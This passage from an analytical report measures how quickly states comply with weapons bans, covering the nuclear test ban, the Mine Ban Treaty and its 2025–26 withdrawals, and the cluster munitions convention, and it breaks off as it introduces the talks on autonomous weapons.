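The lag for all states is 21 years, from the treaty's adoption in 1996 to North Korea's test in 2017. The lag for the states counted as parties is zero, because no state is known to have tested after ratifying. The zero lag is weak evidence about the treaty's influence, however, since Britain, France and Russia had stopped testing before they ratified, and the other ratifying states had never tested.

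Under the five-year rule, the all-states lag ended in 2022. An observer applying the same rule in 2004 would have wrongly recorded a lag of two years, ending with the tests in India and Pakistan. North Korea's later tests extended the lag by 19 years.

The American claims of Chinese and Russian tests could change both figures. A confirmed Chinese explosion in June 2020 would lengthen the all-states lag to 24 years, but the lag for ratifying states would stay at zero because China has not ratified. A confirmed Russian test between 2000 and 2023, when Russia was a ratifier, would raise the lag for ratifying states above zero. Neither claim counts as confirmed, since no international body has established it and both governments deny it. In October 2026, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* still found no state openly violating the ban. If the United States exploded a device in 2028,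 the all-states lag would grow to at least 32 years.

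## Antipersonnel landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 could enter into force once any 40 states had ratified it, unlike the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. It did so on 1 March 1999, less than 18 months after its adoption. Its supporters achieved this speed by negotiating without a consensus rule, and several of the largest military powers did not join.

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it, whether that person is a soldier or a child. It can stay live for decades after the war ends.

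### The rules of 1980 and 1996

In October 1980 governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which included a protocol on mines. The protocol prohibited armies from aiming mines at civilians or laying them indiscriminately, and required them to record the location of preplanned minefields. It did not limit production or trade and provided no inspectors. It also covered only wars between states and a few wars of liberation, but much of the mine-laying in the 1980s took place in civil wars such as those in Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique.

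At France's request, the parties met in Vienna in the autumn of 1995 to revise the protocol. The meeting worked by consensus and ended without agreement. Two further sessions in Geneva produced a new version on 3 May 1996, which covers civil wars and bans antipersonnel mines that metal detectors cannot find. Armies that lay antipersonnel mines outside fenced and guarded fields must use types that destroy or disable themselves. At most one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. States could delay these technical rules for nine years.

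The revised protocol suited armies that could afford self-destructing mines, and it let every state keep antipersonnel mines. Campaigners for a ban, who had followed the talks, concluded that a forum in which China, India, Pakistan and Russia each had a veto would never agree to one.

### The Ottawa Process

Six non-governmental organisations had founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. During the Geneva sessions, campaigners met officials from the few governments that favoured a ban, and Canada offered to host a conference. Fifty states took part in Ottawa in October 1996, and 24 more sent observers. On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited them all to return by December 1997 to sign a treaty. He had warned very few governments beforehand, and some of Canada's allies were annoyed.

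Austria had already drafted a text, and governments discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels in the first half of 1997. The United States wanted to hold the talks in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, but that body never began them. In Brussels, supporters of a ban signed a declaration listing the ban's main elements, and only states that endorsed it could take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo that September. The Oslo rules also allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. Opponents could therefore attend as observers but could not block the text.

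The United States joined the negotiations late and asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of several years, permission to keep the antipersonnel mines that protect its antitank mines, and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other delegations refused. The United States dropped its proposals on 17 September, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day. In December 122 states signed it, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

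Parties may never "under any circumstances" use, make, acquire, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear mined land, though they can ask for more time to clear it. The treaty allows no reservations. A party can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months run out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. The treaty has no standing inspectorate.

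### How campaigners changed the argument

Richard Price, who had studied the taboo on gas, explained the campaign's success in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). In his account, surgeons and aid workers who had treated amputees first helped make mines a public issue by publishing what they had seen, along with estimates of the number of victims and of mines in the ground. Some of these estimates later proved much too high. Networks of campaigners then raised the issue in many countries at once. They also grafted the new norm onto older ones by arguing that mines violated the existing duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians and by likening mines to poison gas.

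According to Price, the campaigners' last step was to reverse the burden of proof, so that governments had to explain in public why they needed mines, rather than campaigners having to show that mines were useless. Many governments had trouble doing so. A study for the International Committee of the Red Cross in 1996 examined 26 conflicts and found little evidence that antipersonnel mines had decided any of them. That April, 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

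Price's account explains well why so many governments changed their minds within about two years, since the mines had not changed. But the campaign was most persuasive among governments with the least military need for mines. The United States stayed out because of the defence of South Korea, Finland did not join until 2012 because of its long border with Russia, and India, Pakistan and both Koreas never joined. Price's theory implies that governments that had accepted the stigma should have continued to reject mines even when they came to look useful again, which the war in Ukraine later tested.

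### Trade, production and stockpiles

Exports of antipersonnel mines stopped almost at once. The United States suspended its exports in October 1992, and at least eight other states that remain outside the treaty, including China, India and Russia, later adopted formal moratoria. From 1999 until late 2024, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines did not conclusively document any transfers between states. Iran says it stopped exporting in 1997, but deminers in Afghanistan later found hundreds of Iranian mines date-stamped 1999 and 2000, and in August 2025 an Iranian defence ministry website was advertising two types for export.

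Trade in antipersonnel mines had largely stopped before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused the halt. Campaign pressure probably did, helped by the low price of mines, which earned exporters little.

Production also fell quickly. The campaign counts 51 past and present producers, and as many as 40 have stopped production, including Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States, none of which is a party to the treaty. It still lists twelve states as producers, all outside the treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing mines. The other eight are listed because they have not promised to stop permanently. In 2021 the Indian army reportedly began to receive 700,000 mines of a new design, and South Korea plans to mass-produce an artillery-delivered type in 2030 or 2031.

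Destroying stocks took longer, but most parties met their deadlines. Of the 166 parties in late 2025, 94 had destroyed a total of more than 55 million mines, and 67 had never had any or had only had them for training. Belarus, Greece and Turkey missed their deadline of March 2008. Turkey finished in 2011 and Belarus in 2017, but Greece still has 261,347 of its original 1.6 million mines. Ukraine missed its deadline in June 2010 and has reported the same 3.4 million mines every year since 2020. Nearly all are PFM mines, small plastic devices that rockets or drones can scatter. Their liquid explosive makes them hard to dispose of safely.

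Estimated stocks in states outside the treaty also fell, from about 160 million mines in 1999 to perhaps fewer than 50 million, but mostly because the estimate for China changed. The campaign used to estimate that China had 110 million mines. In 2014 China said it had fewer than five million, without making clear how it had counted. Russia has the largest remaining stock, 26.5 million.

### Clearance

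In 2014 the parties set a goal of clearing all their mined land by 2025. By the time of the 2025 report, only five had finished since the goal was set. Of the 32 states that still had a deadline, 26 had been working on clearance for at least 20 years. Thirteen states asked for extensions in 2025 alone. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' press release *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025) reports that 31 parties have finished clearance since 1999. According to UN News (2025), Oman finished in 2025, the first party to do so in five years, and one of the campaign's researchers said that 2030 seems to have replaced 2025 as the target.

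As with chemical weapons, slow clearance is often poor evidence that a state is resisting the norm. Many affected states are poor, some are still at war, and deminers have to check suspect ground metre by metre. Parties returned 1,115 square kilometres to use in 2024, 80 per cent of it through non-technical survey, which uses records and interviews to rule out mines. In 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), a notice from the British demining charity Mines Advisory Group. But nine parties with deadlines returned no land to use in 2024 or did not report on it. The United States, one of the largest donors, froze its funding in 2025.

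### Governments that use mines

Successive editions of *Landmine Monitor* list the governments whose forces laid antipersonnel mines, usually over the year or so before publication.

| Edition | Governments using mines | Which |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | at least 13 | Angola, Myanmar, Russia and others |
| 2003 | at least 6 | India, Iraq, Myanmar, Nepal, Pakistan, Russia |
| 2005 | 3 | Myanmar, Nepal, Russia |
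| 2008 | 2 | Myanmar, Russia |
| 2010 | 1 | Myanmar |
| 2015 | 3 | Myanmar, North Korea, Syria |
| 2018 | 1 | Myanmar |
| 2022 | 2 | Myanmar, Russia |
| 2025 | 5 | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine |

The number of states laying antipersonnel mines fell from at least 13 to one within a decade, mostly because states outside the treaty stopped. India and Pakistan mined their border heavily during a crisis in 2001 and 2002, then stopped when it passed. Angola, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, kept laying mines until its civil war ended in 2002. Part of the decline therefore came from particular conflicts ending. The count also ignores how many mines each state lays, so North Korea, which has been mining its borders, counts the same as Russia, which has mined large parts of Ukraine.

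Casualty figures cannot replace this list. Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, up from 6,279 in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll partly to new use and production of mines. But Syria's casualties rose by 587, about nine tenths of the net increase, according to the 2025 report and Dominican Republic Post's *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera. Syria's increase came from people returning to land mined during the civil war. Armed groups also cause many casualties with improvised mines, and these are not breaches by states.

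### The United States outside the treaty

The United States is the best example of a state that behaved much like a party to the treaty without joining it. Its forces last used antipersonnel mines in large numbers in the 1991 Gulf War, and the only later use on record is a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Its written policy has changed far more than its practice. Clinton aimed to join the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon could find alternatives, and George W. Bush abandoned that aim in 2004. Obama restricted the use of mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Biden restored it in June 2022.

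Biden's policy also ruled out exporting mines or helping others to use them outside Korea. But on 20 November 2024, five days before the treaty's review conference in Cambodia, his administration announced that it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. A second transfer followed in December. These transfers ended the one part of the norm that had held almost everywhere for 25 years, and at least 29 countries expressed concern. In December 2025 the Washington Post reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had ordered the Pentagon to drop Biden's limits on the use of mines.

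The policy in force therefore had little effect on what American forces did in the field. In most of the wars they fought during this period, they moved constantly and controlled the air, so they had little use for minefields. The policy reversals have mattered more for other countries, because each president could send mines to an ally, or stop sending them, without breaking any treaty.

Support for the treaty in the UN General Assembly has grown even as the number of landmine users has risen again. The yearly resolution supporting it won 142 votes in 1997 and 173 in 2024. No state voted against it until 2023, and Russia cast the only vote against it in 2024. The United States has abstained every year.

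### Russia, Myanmar and Ukraine

Myanmar's armed forces have laid mines every year since the International Campaign to Ban Landmines began reporting, and have laid more since about 2023, as their war with armed opposition groups has grown. Since February 2022, Russian forces have laid at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine, some made as recently as 2021. The campaign calls this the most widespread use in decades. Human Rights Watch verified videos of Russian drones dropping PFM mines on residential areas of Kherson. Russia is not a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, but it is a party to the revised CCW protocol of 1996, which forbids indiscriminate mine-laying.

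Evidence has built up slowly that Ukraine, a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, has used antipersonnel mines. In January 2023 Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian rockets had scattered PFM mines in and around the occupied city of Izium in 2022, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. Two months later a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Ukrainian forces had "likely" used such mines there. Ukraine said it was investigating, and still said so in June 2025. Ukraine had PFM mines when the war came because they make up almost all of the stock it should have destroyed by 2010.

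Later evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian soldiers. In January 2025 a unit posted pictures of American artillery shells that each carry 36 antipersonnel mines. Other units showed mines dropped by drones, including a 3D-printed type called "Wing", and one group raised money online to make 10,000 mines. A Ukrainian commander described homemade mines to Le Monde in April 2025. The campaign could not establish where most of these mines fell or how many there were, and Ukraine still officially reports that it produces none. Mine Action Review, which assesses clearance worldwide, nevertheless called Ukraine's use a grave breach, according to ReliefWeb's *clearing the mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025).

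On 18 July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty until the war ended. The explanatory note to its draft suspension law relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in narrow cases lets a state suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine argued that when it joined the Mine Ban Treaty it was counting on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

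The campaign replies that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out this argument in wartime, but the article provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities. The campaign's other argument is much better. The Mine Ban Treaty applies "under any circumstances" and keeps a party at war from withdrawing, so the states that negotiated it clearly foresaw war and decided that the ban should continue through it. Suspension would free Ukraine from the ban during the war, which the withdrawal clause is meant to prevent.

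Thailand and Cambodia, both parties to the treaty, disagree about who laid the mines that injured Thai soldiers patrolling near their border in July and August 2025. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new Soviet-designed PMN-2 mines there. A British specialist who examined pictures of the mines judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia denies laying them and says they date from its earlier wars. Thailand asked for an explanation through the treaty's procedure, and Cambodia answered in October 2025, but no international body has settled who laid the mines.

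### Five withdrawals

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They argued that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. Finland followed on 1 April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more versatile ways to prepare for changes in its security. Lithuania had already left the ban on cluster munitions that March.

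The three Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. No state had withdrawn before. Lebanon has since joined, and the treaty now has 162 parties, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they intend to make mines. In October 2026 Al Jazeera reported that Finland was seeking a million mines, and a month later Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Europe was planning antipersonnel mines again.

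Critics of the withdrawals could cite the armed forces of three of the five countries. In January 2024, the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that far more efficient weapons were available, that mines did little against mechanised troops, and that guarding minefields constantly would tie up too many people. The commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that an expert assessment had found no current need to leave the treaty. Three months later, Estonia's defence minister recommended withdrawal. Finland's military said in 2022 that it did not consider the mines a critical capability. The Finnish government carried out its own review in March 2025 but did not publish it.

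The military case for withdrawal is stronger than these quotations suggest. By 2025 much of the fighting in Ukraine consisted of small groups of Russian infantry advancing on foot, and President Zelensky had called the American mines essential for stopping them. Drones had also made it easier to lay mines quickly in front of an attacker. The governments may have learned from this, but the timing suggests that politics mattered at least as much, because the war was almost three years old when the Estonian assessment found no need to leave.

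The humanitarian objections are separate from the military argument. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the withdrawals risked weakening the protection of civilians. At least 22 parties expressed concern, as did the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who warned that the consensus against mines was starting to fracture. Most of the 162 remaining parties have said little, and the campaign describes the public reaction as relatively muted.

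The withdrawals are evidence against Price's expectation that a stigma, once accepted, would shape what governments regard as useful. All five governments had taken part in the treaty's meetings, voted for the yearly UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines, yet they gave up the ban within months of judging it a handicap. Ukraine still denies making mines and Cambodia denies laying them, which they would be unlikely to do if the stigma had disappeared.

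### The lag

Across all states, the lag is at least 28 years, from the treaty's adoption in 1997 to Russia's and Myanmar's use of mines in 2025, and it has not ended. It would not have ended at any point under the five-year rule, because government forces have laid mines somewhere almost every year since 1997.

The parties' lag depends on how much proof one asks for.

| What counts as a breach by a party | Last breach | Years from 1997 | Status |
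|---|---|---|---|
| Use that the state has admitted | 2011, Yemen | 14 | ended |
| Use that a UN inquiry judged likely | 2022, Ukraine | 25 | running |
| Use that *Landmine Monitor* reports | 2025, Ukraine | at least 28 | running |

In 2013 Yemen admitted that its forces had laid mines two years earlier, during an uprising that threatened the government, which was the first confirmed use by a party. Until that use, 14 years after adoption, the parties' lag would have stood at zero. The better figure is now at least 28 years, because it would be unreasonable to treat the lag as ended when one party has asked for mines, received them and told the UN that it no longer considers itself bound for the time being. The evidence for this figure is weaker than the evidence for Russia, and Yemen remains the last confirmed case under a strict reading of the rule that a state must admit an act or an international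 body must establish it.

Few parties have faced a serious military threat while bound by the treaty. Afghanistan, Colombia and Iraq all fought insurgents who laid many mines, and there is no confirmed case of their governments laying antipersonnel mines in return. Afghanistan's government kept to the ban until the Taliban overthrew it in 2021. These cases are some evidence that states follow the ban under threat, but all three governments had American support, and an army that needs to keep roads open against guerrillas gains little from minefields. Ukraine is the only party to have faced a full invasion by a stronger neighbour, and it used antipersonnel mines within the first year.

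The withdrawal clause gives other threatened states a reason to leave before a war starts. If Finland or Estonia had stayed in the treaty and then been attacked, neither could have lawfully left until the war ended.

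## Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that usually opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive submunitions over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and then act like landmines, killing farmers and children who disturb them years later. The United States dropped about 270 million submunitions on Laos between 1964 and 1973. Roughly 30 per cent did not explode, leaving about 80 million in the ground, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026).

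Willing governments negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the forums that require consensus, as they had the landmine ban, and most of the main users stayed away. No party to the treaty is confirmed to have used the weapon, but it is unclear whether the treaty has changed the conduct of governments that refuse to join.

### From Lebanon to Dublin

In the summer of 2006, Israel fought Hezbollah, an armed Lebanese movement, for 34 days and fired an estimated four million submunitions into southern Lebanon. Jan Egeland, the UN's humanitarian chief, said that 90 per cent of the strikes came in the last three days, when a ceasefire was already in sight. Up to a million submunitions lay unexploded in villages and fields as people returned home.

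In November 2006 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva. About 25 states wanted to negotiate rules on cluster munitions, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and China were among those that refused. The conference agreed only to further discussions on explosive remnants of war. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, then invited willing governments to Oslo.

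In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments that met in Oslo endorsed a declaration that set the aim of concluding a treaty by the end of 2008 to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Governments worked on the text in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and only those that endorsed a second declaration, drawn up in Wellington, could take full part in the final talks in Dublin. The Dublin rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The delegates never held one, but governments that objected knew they could be outvoted. Campaigners from the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of non-governmental organisations, sat in the negotiating rooms and could speak. Some campaigners now propose this model, known as the Oslo Process, for autonomous weapons.

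Britain came to the Dublin conference hoping to keep two types of cluster munition. One was an artillery shell carrying the M85, an Israeli-designed submunition with a self-destruct device meant to limit duds to 1%. Norwegian researchers and deminers who studied M85s in Lebanon had found failure rates of up to about 10%. As the conference opened on 19 May 2008, nine retired British commanders argued in a letter to The Times for giving up the weapon. On 28 May the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would withdraw both types. This weakened the case for exempting newer models, because one of the M85's main owners no longer defended it.

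The conference adopted the treaty two days later, with 107 states taking full part, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010. Parties may not use, make, acquire, keep or transfer cluster munitions. They have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land, with extensions possible. One concession exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one is heavy, seeks out a single target and can disable itself electronically. Another, demanded by several American allies, lets parties fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions.

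In the consensus forum, the United States later backed a weaker rule that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states blocked it in 2011 because they thought it would legitimize newer ones.

### What the parties have done

The convention has 112 parties. Another 12 states, including Angola, Indonesia and Kenya, have signed but not ratified. Human Rights Watch (2026) includes both groups in its figure of 124 members. Few states are still joining. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that 86 states had ratified by September 2015 and only 11 more have done so since. Cyprus, a signatory, has said since 2013 that it cannot ratify until the security situation on the island is resolved.

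The parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million submunitions. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the coalition's latest findings, counts 42 states that did so. The coalition says they finished in December 2023. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) counts 41 states and says the last two, Peru and South Africa, finished in 2024, probably because it goes by their formal declarations. Six parties still keep a few live munitions for training, and Germany has the most, with 50.

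Seventy of the 112 parties had no stocks to destroy, so Britain is a better test of the treaty's influence. It used cluster munitions in the Falklands, the Gulf, Kosovo and Iraq, but not in Libya in 2011. By then, however, it had guided bombs and was fighting a much weaker enemy, so it gave up little by not using them. No party has yet faced an invasion by a stronger neighbour, as non-party Ukraine has.

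The parties' record of non-use is now in some doubt. On 15 and 17 May 2026, air strikes hit two places in northern Mali, a party since 2010. According to *Mali*, a profile by Mine Action Review, a research group that assesses clearance, photographs and video from the second site show unexploded submunitions and part of a Russian-made RBK-500, a bomb that holds 565 submunitions. Mali's armed forces claimed both strikes but did not say what they had dropped. The government rejects the accusation that it used cluster munitions as unverified, and fighting has kept independent investigators away.

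The bombs may have come from Africa Corps, the Russian force that supports Mali's army. Mali would still be responsible according to Mine Action Review, which holds parties responsible for foreign forces they contract. The coalition accepts that cluster munitions were used in Mali but has not established who used them.

### Use, production and transfers outside the treaty

States outside the convention have used cluster munitions in nearly every year since 2008. Russia and Georgia fired them at each other less than three months after the Dublin conference. Only some of the governments that have used them admit it.

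| Government | Where and when | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | against Russian forces, 2008 | admitted it |
| Russia | Georgia, 2008; Ukraine, since 2022 | denied it |
| Thailand | Cambodia, 2011 and 2025 | admitted it both times |
| Syria | rebel-held areas, 2012–24 | denied it |
| Saudi-led coalition | Yemen, 2015–17 | denied it, then admitted using a British-made bomb |
| Ukraine | eastern Ukraine, 2014–15; against Russia, since 2022 | denied it in 2014, open about it since 2023 |

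The states that used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026 were Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, according to the coalition's findings, published by Mine Action Canada (2026). Iran repeatedly fired missiles with cluster warheads at Israel in 2026. The coalition could not verify reports that Pakistan had used cluster munitions in Afghanistan, according to Handicap International. A researcher said in The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) that the coalition also could not verify allegations against Israel in Lebanon and Palestine, or against Israel or the United States in Iran.

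Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, compared with 314 in 2024. Attacks caused 946 of the 2025 casualties, and unexploded bomblets from earlier attacks caused the other 117. At least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine. Part of the increase is because the 2024 figure left out soldiers. Civilians made up 87 per cent of the 2025 casualties whose status was recorded. If that share holds for all of them, about 925 civilians were killed or injured, still nearly three times the 2024 figure.

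Eighteen states, none of them party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, make these weapons or reserve the right to. The Cluster Munition Coalition found evidence of new production in nine: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Israel's last known manufacturer had stopped making them by 2020, but in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. North Korean cluster munitions fired by Russian forces were found in Ukraine in 2025.

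The United States transferred cluster munitions to Ukraine at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024, without disclosing the quantities. Some of the weapons crossed Germany, which is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention bans parties from assisting in transfers but does not mention transit, and its members disagree about whether the ban covers transit.

In early August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a much larger transfer to Ukraine. Turkey is the seller, but the US must authorise the deal because Turkey holds the weapons under American licences. The $256 million package includes 12 rocket launchers and, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026), cluster munitions in the form of 47,000 artillery shells, 2,524 rockets and 70 ballistic missiles. Together these munitions hold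 about 10.2 million submunitions, more than a twentieth of the total that the convention's parties have destroyed. The shells hold 8.5 million of these, and in 1994 the US Army retired the howitzers that fired them.

Congress did not object to the sale within the 15 days it had to do so, and Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said in late August that talks were continuing (Nazli, 2026, *Ankara 'incompetence' exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*). Bulgarian companies are among the intermediaries. As a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, Bulgaria must prevent and punish such dealings by companies under its jurisdiction.

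### Does the ban restrain states that never joined?

Campaigners have long argued that the convention reduces the use of cluster munitions. *Preventing human suffering from cluster bombs*, written by the British disarmament group Article 36 five years after the convention took effect, argued that the treaty had made use "much less likely" and would eventually end it. The number of users has not fallen since. In 2015 armies or armed groups used cluster munitions in five countries, and in the year to mid-2026 five governments used them. These counts measure slightly different things, but they don't suggest a decline like the one in the number of governments laying landmines.

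As with gas, denials show that states outside the treaty recognise the norm. President Putin said in July 2023 that Russia had large stocks of cluster munitions but had not used them, although investigators had by then documented hundreds of Russian attacks. In 2023 Turkey denied a report that it had sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US Congress records show* reports that photographs published that August showed Turkish-made shells in Ukrainian hands, though import records named a Romanian state company as the shipper.

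The norm changed what Russian officials said but had no visible effect on the army's use of cluster munitions. Governments have also become more open about these weapons. Ukraine denied using them in 2014 but has publicly asked for them since 2023. A Thai military spokesperson confirmed the cluster munition attacks on Cambodia in 2025, according to Mine Action Canada.

Weeks after the Dublin conference, the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, signed a policy under which American forces would, from 2019, use only cluster munitions that left no more than one per cent of their submunitions unexploded. Congress has restricted exports every year since 2009. American forces have not used the weapon in their own operations since 2009, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026). Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would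 stop making cluster munitions, blaming falling orders and the political difficulty of getting foreign sales approved.

The United States set these limits aside when its military needs changed. The Pentagon dropped its 2019 deadline in November 2017 because it had no replacement ready. President Biden used a provision for aid vital to American security to bypass the export restrictions and supply Ukraine. Between 2009 and 2022, American forces mostly fought insurgents and had little use for weapons designed to hit massed troops and vehicles, which partly explains their restraint in those years. If an inquiry confirmed the allegation that the United States used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026, its record of non-use would also have ended.

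The clearest case of the treaty influencing a state that had not joined it is in Yemen. In December 2016 the Saudi-led coalition admitted, after months of denial, that it had dropped British-made BL755 cluster bombs, and said it would stop. Britain, a party to the convention and one of Saudi Arabia's main arms suppliers, had been asking about the bombs for months. But Saudi-led forces fired Brazilian-made cluster rockets in 2017, so Britain's influence seems to have covered only the weapons it had supplied.

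Reputational worries also shape how governments transfer the weapon. Arms exporters often split sensitive deals into shipments too small for Congress to publish, Nazli reports, and Turkish sources blamed incompetence for the public notice of the 2026 sale. Turkey also had reason to be discreet because it trades heavily with Russia, which demanded that the sale stop. Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions* reports that Ukraine promised Washington in writing not to fire the American munitions into populated urban areas, and that US officials said it had kept to the limits. Biden's officials defended the transfers partly by claiming that these munitions left far fewer duds than Russian ones. Promises like Ukraine's may well have spared some civilians, though they limit the weapon's use without banning it.

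A state's vote on the convention is a poor guide to its conduct. Twenty states outside the convention regularly vote for the yearly UN General Assembly resolution supporting it, including China, which still makes cluster munitions, and Thailand, which fired them in 2025. In December 2025 the resolution passed with 138 votes in favour, up from 121 the year before. Only Russia and the United States voted against it, the United States for the first time.

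The coalition also points to wars in which nobody appears to have used cluster munitions, such as the recent fighting in Sudan and Yemen, where they had been used before. There has also been no sign of their use in Syria since the Assad government fell, although the new government inherited almost no air force. The coalition's Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) adds that Israel and Cambodia, both outside the treaty, have protested against cluster attacks on their own territory. But any victim has reason to protest, and Israel itself used the weapon on a large scale in 2006.

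The convention has made cluster munitions harder to sell, finance and defend in public, and it probably contributed to the long American pause. There is little evidence that it has stopped any state outside it from using them in a war where they seemed useful. It is impossible to tell from the number of users alone whether there would have been even more attacks without the convention.

### Lithuania and the Vientiane conference

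Lithuania had never used, made or stored cluster munitions when its government decided in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It argued that the threat in its region required "a full spectrum of defensive tools, including cluster munitions". It deposited its notice of withdrawal four days before the parties' annual meeting, which it did not attend. When the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave a humanitarian treaty banning a whole class of weapons.

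More than 47 states, the UN secretary-general and 101 Nobel laureates expressed concern or regret about Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention, but Lithuania faced no material penalty. The four states that later left the Mine Ban Treaty along with Lithuania had never joined the convention, and no other party has left it since.

The third review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions met in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. In July its organisers had circulated a draft declaration, *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). The draft condemned use "by any actor, under any circumstances" without naming a user, regretted Lithuania's withdrawal as a possible precedent, and called on the parties concerned to investigate the recent allegations. The conference agreed a new five-year action plan, according to *New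 cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) by CEOBS, a British environmental research group.

Heng Ratana, who heads Cambodia's mine action centre, said afterwards that the conference had strongly condemned any use of cluster munitions. *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026), from Cambodia's state news agency, Agence Kampuchea Presse, reports his claim that Thai forces scattered six to seven million submunitions over Cambodia, affecting 349 villages. His figures come from one side of the conflict. He listed the M85, which Britain had wanted to keep in 2008, among the types his staff had found.

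### The lag

The lag for parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions is zero, because no party is confirmed to have used the weapons since the convention was adopted in May 2008. That figure could change if use by Mali, which is a party, were confirmed.

| Population | Last confirmed breach | Years from 2008 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | none | 0 | ended |
| Parties, if Mali proves responsible for the May 2026 strikes | 2026 | at least 18 | running |
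| All states | 2026, Iran, Russia and others | at least 18 | running |

The evidence for the 2026 cases in the bottom row comes mainly from the coalition. A stricter rule would count only breaches that a state admits or an international body establishes. Under that rule, the lag would still be at least 17 years, because Thailand has admitted a breach.

The parties' lag for stockpiles is about 15 years, from adoption to the destruction of the last declared munitions in 2023. Under the five-year rule, this cannot be confirmed until 2028. The all-states lag for use cannot end before 2031, and that date would probably move later if Turkey's old shells reach Ukraine.

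## Autonomous weapons and frontier AI

Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose consensus rule had already frustrated supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions. On 21 November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties agreed to spend two more years writing an instrument, but left open whether it will be legally binding. No treaty text exists, so we cannot yet measure how long states take to follow this norm, although armies already use weapons that come close to what the talks describe. The rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, are newer and consist mostly of company promises, some of which researchers have checked.

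### Twelve years of talks

In the spring of 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, asked states to stop developing and using "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on rules. At about the same time, non-governmental organisations, several of which had worked on landmines and cluster munitions, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In November the CCW's parties agreed to take up the subject.

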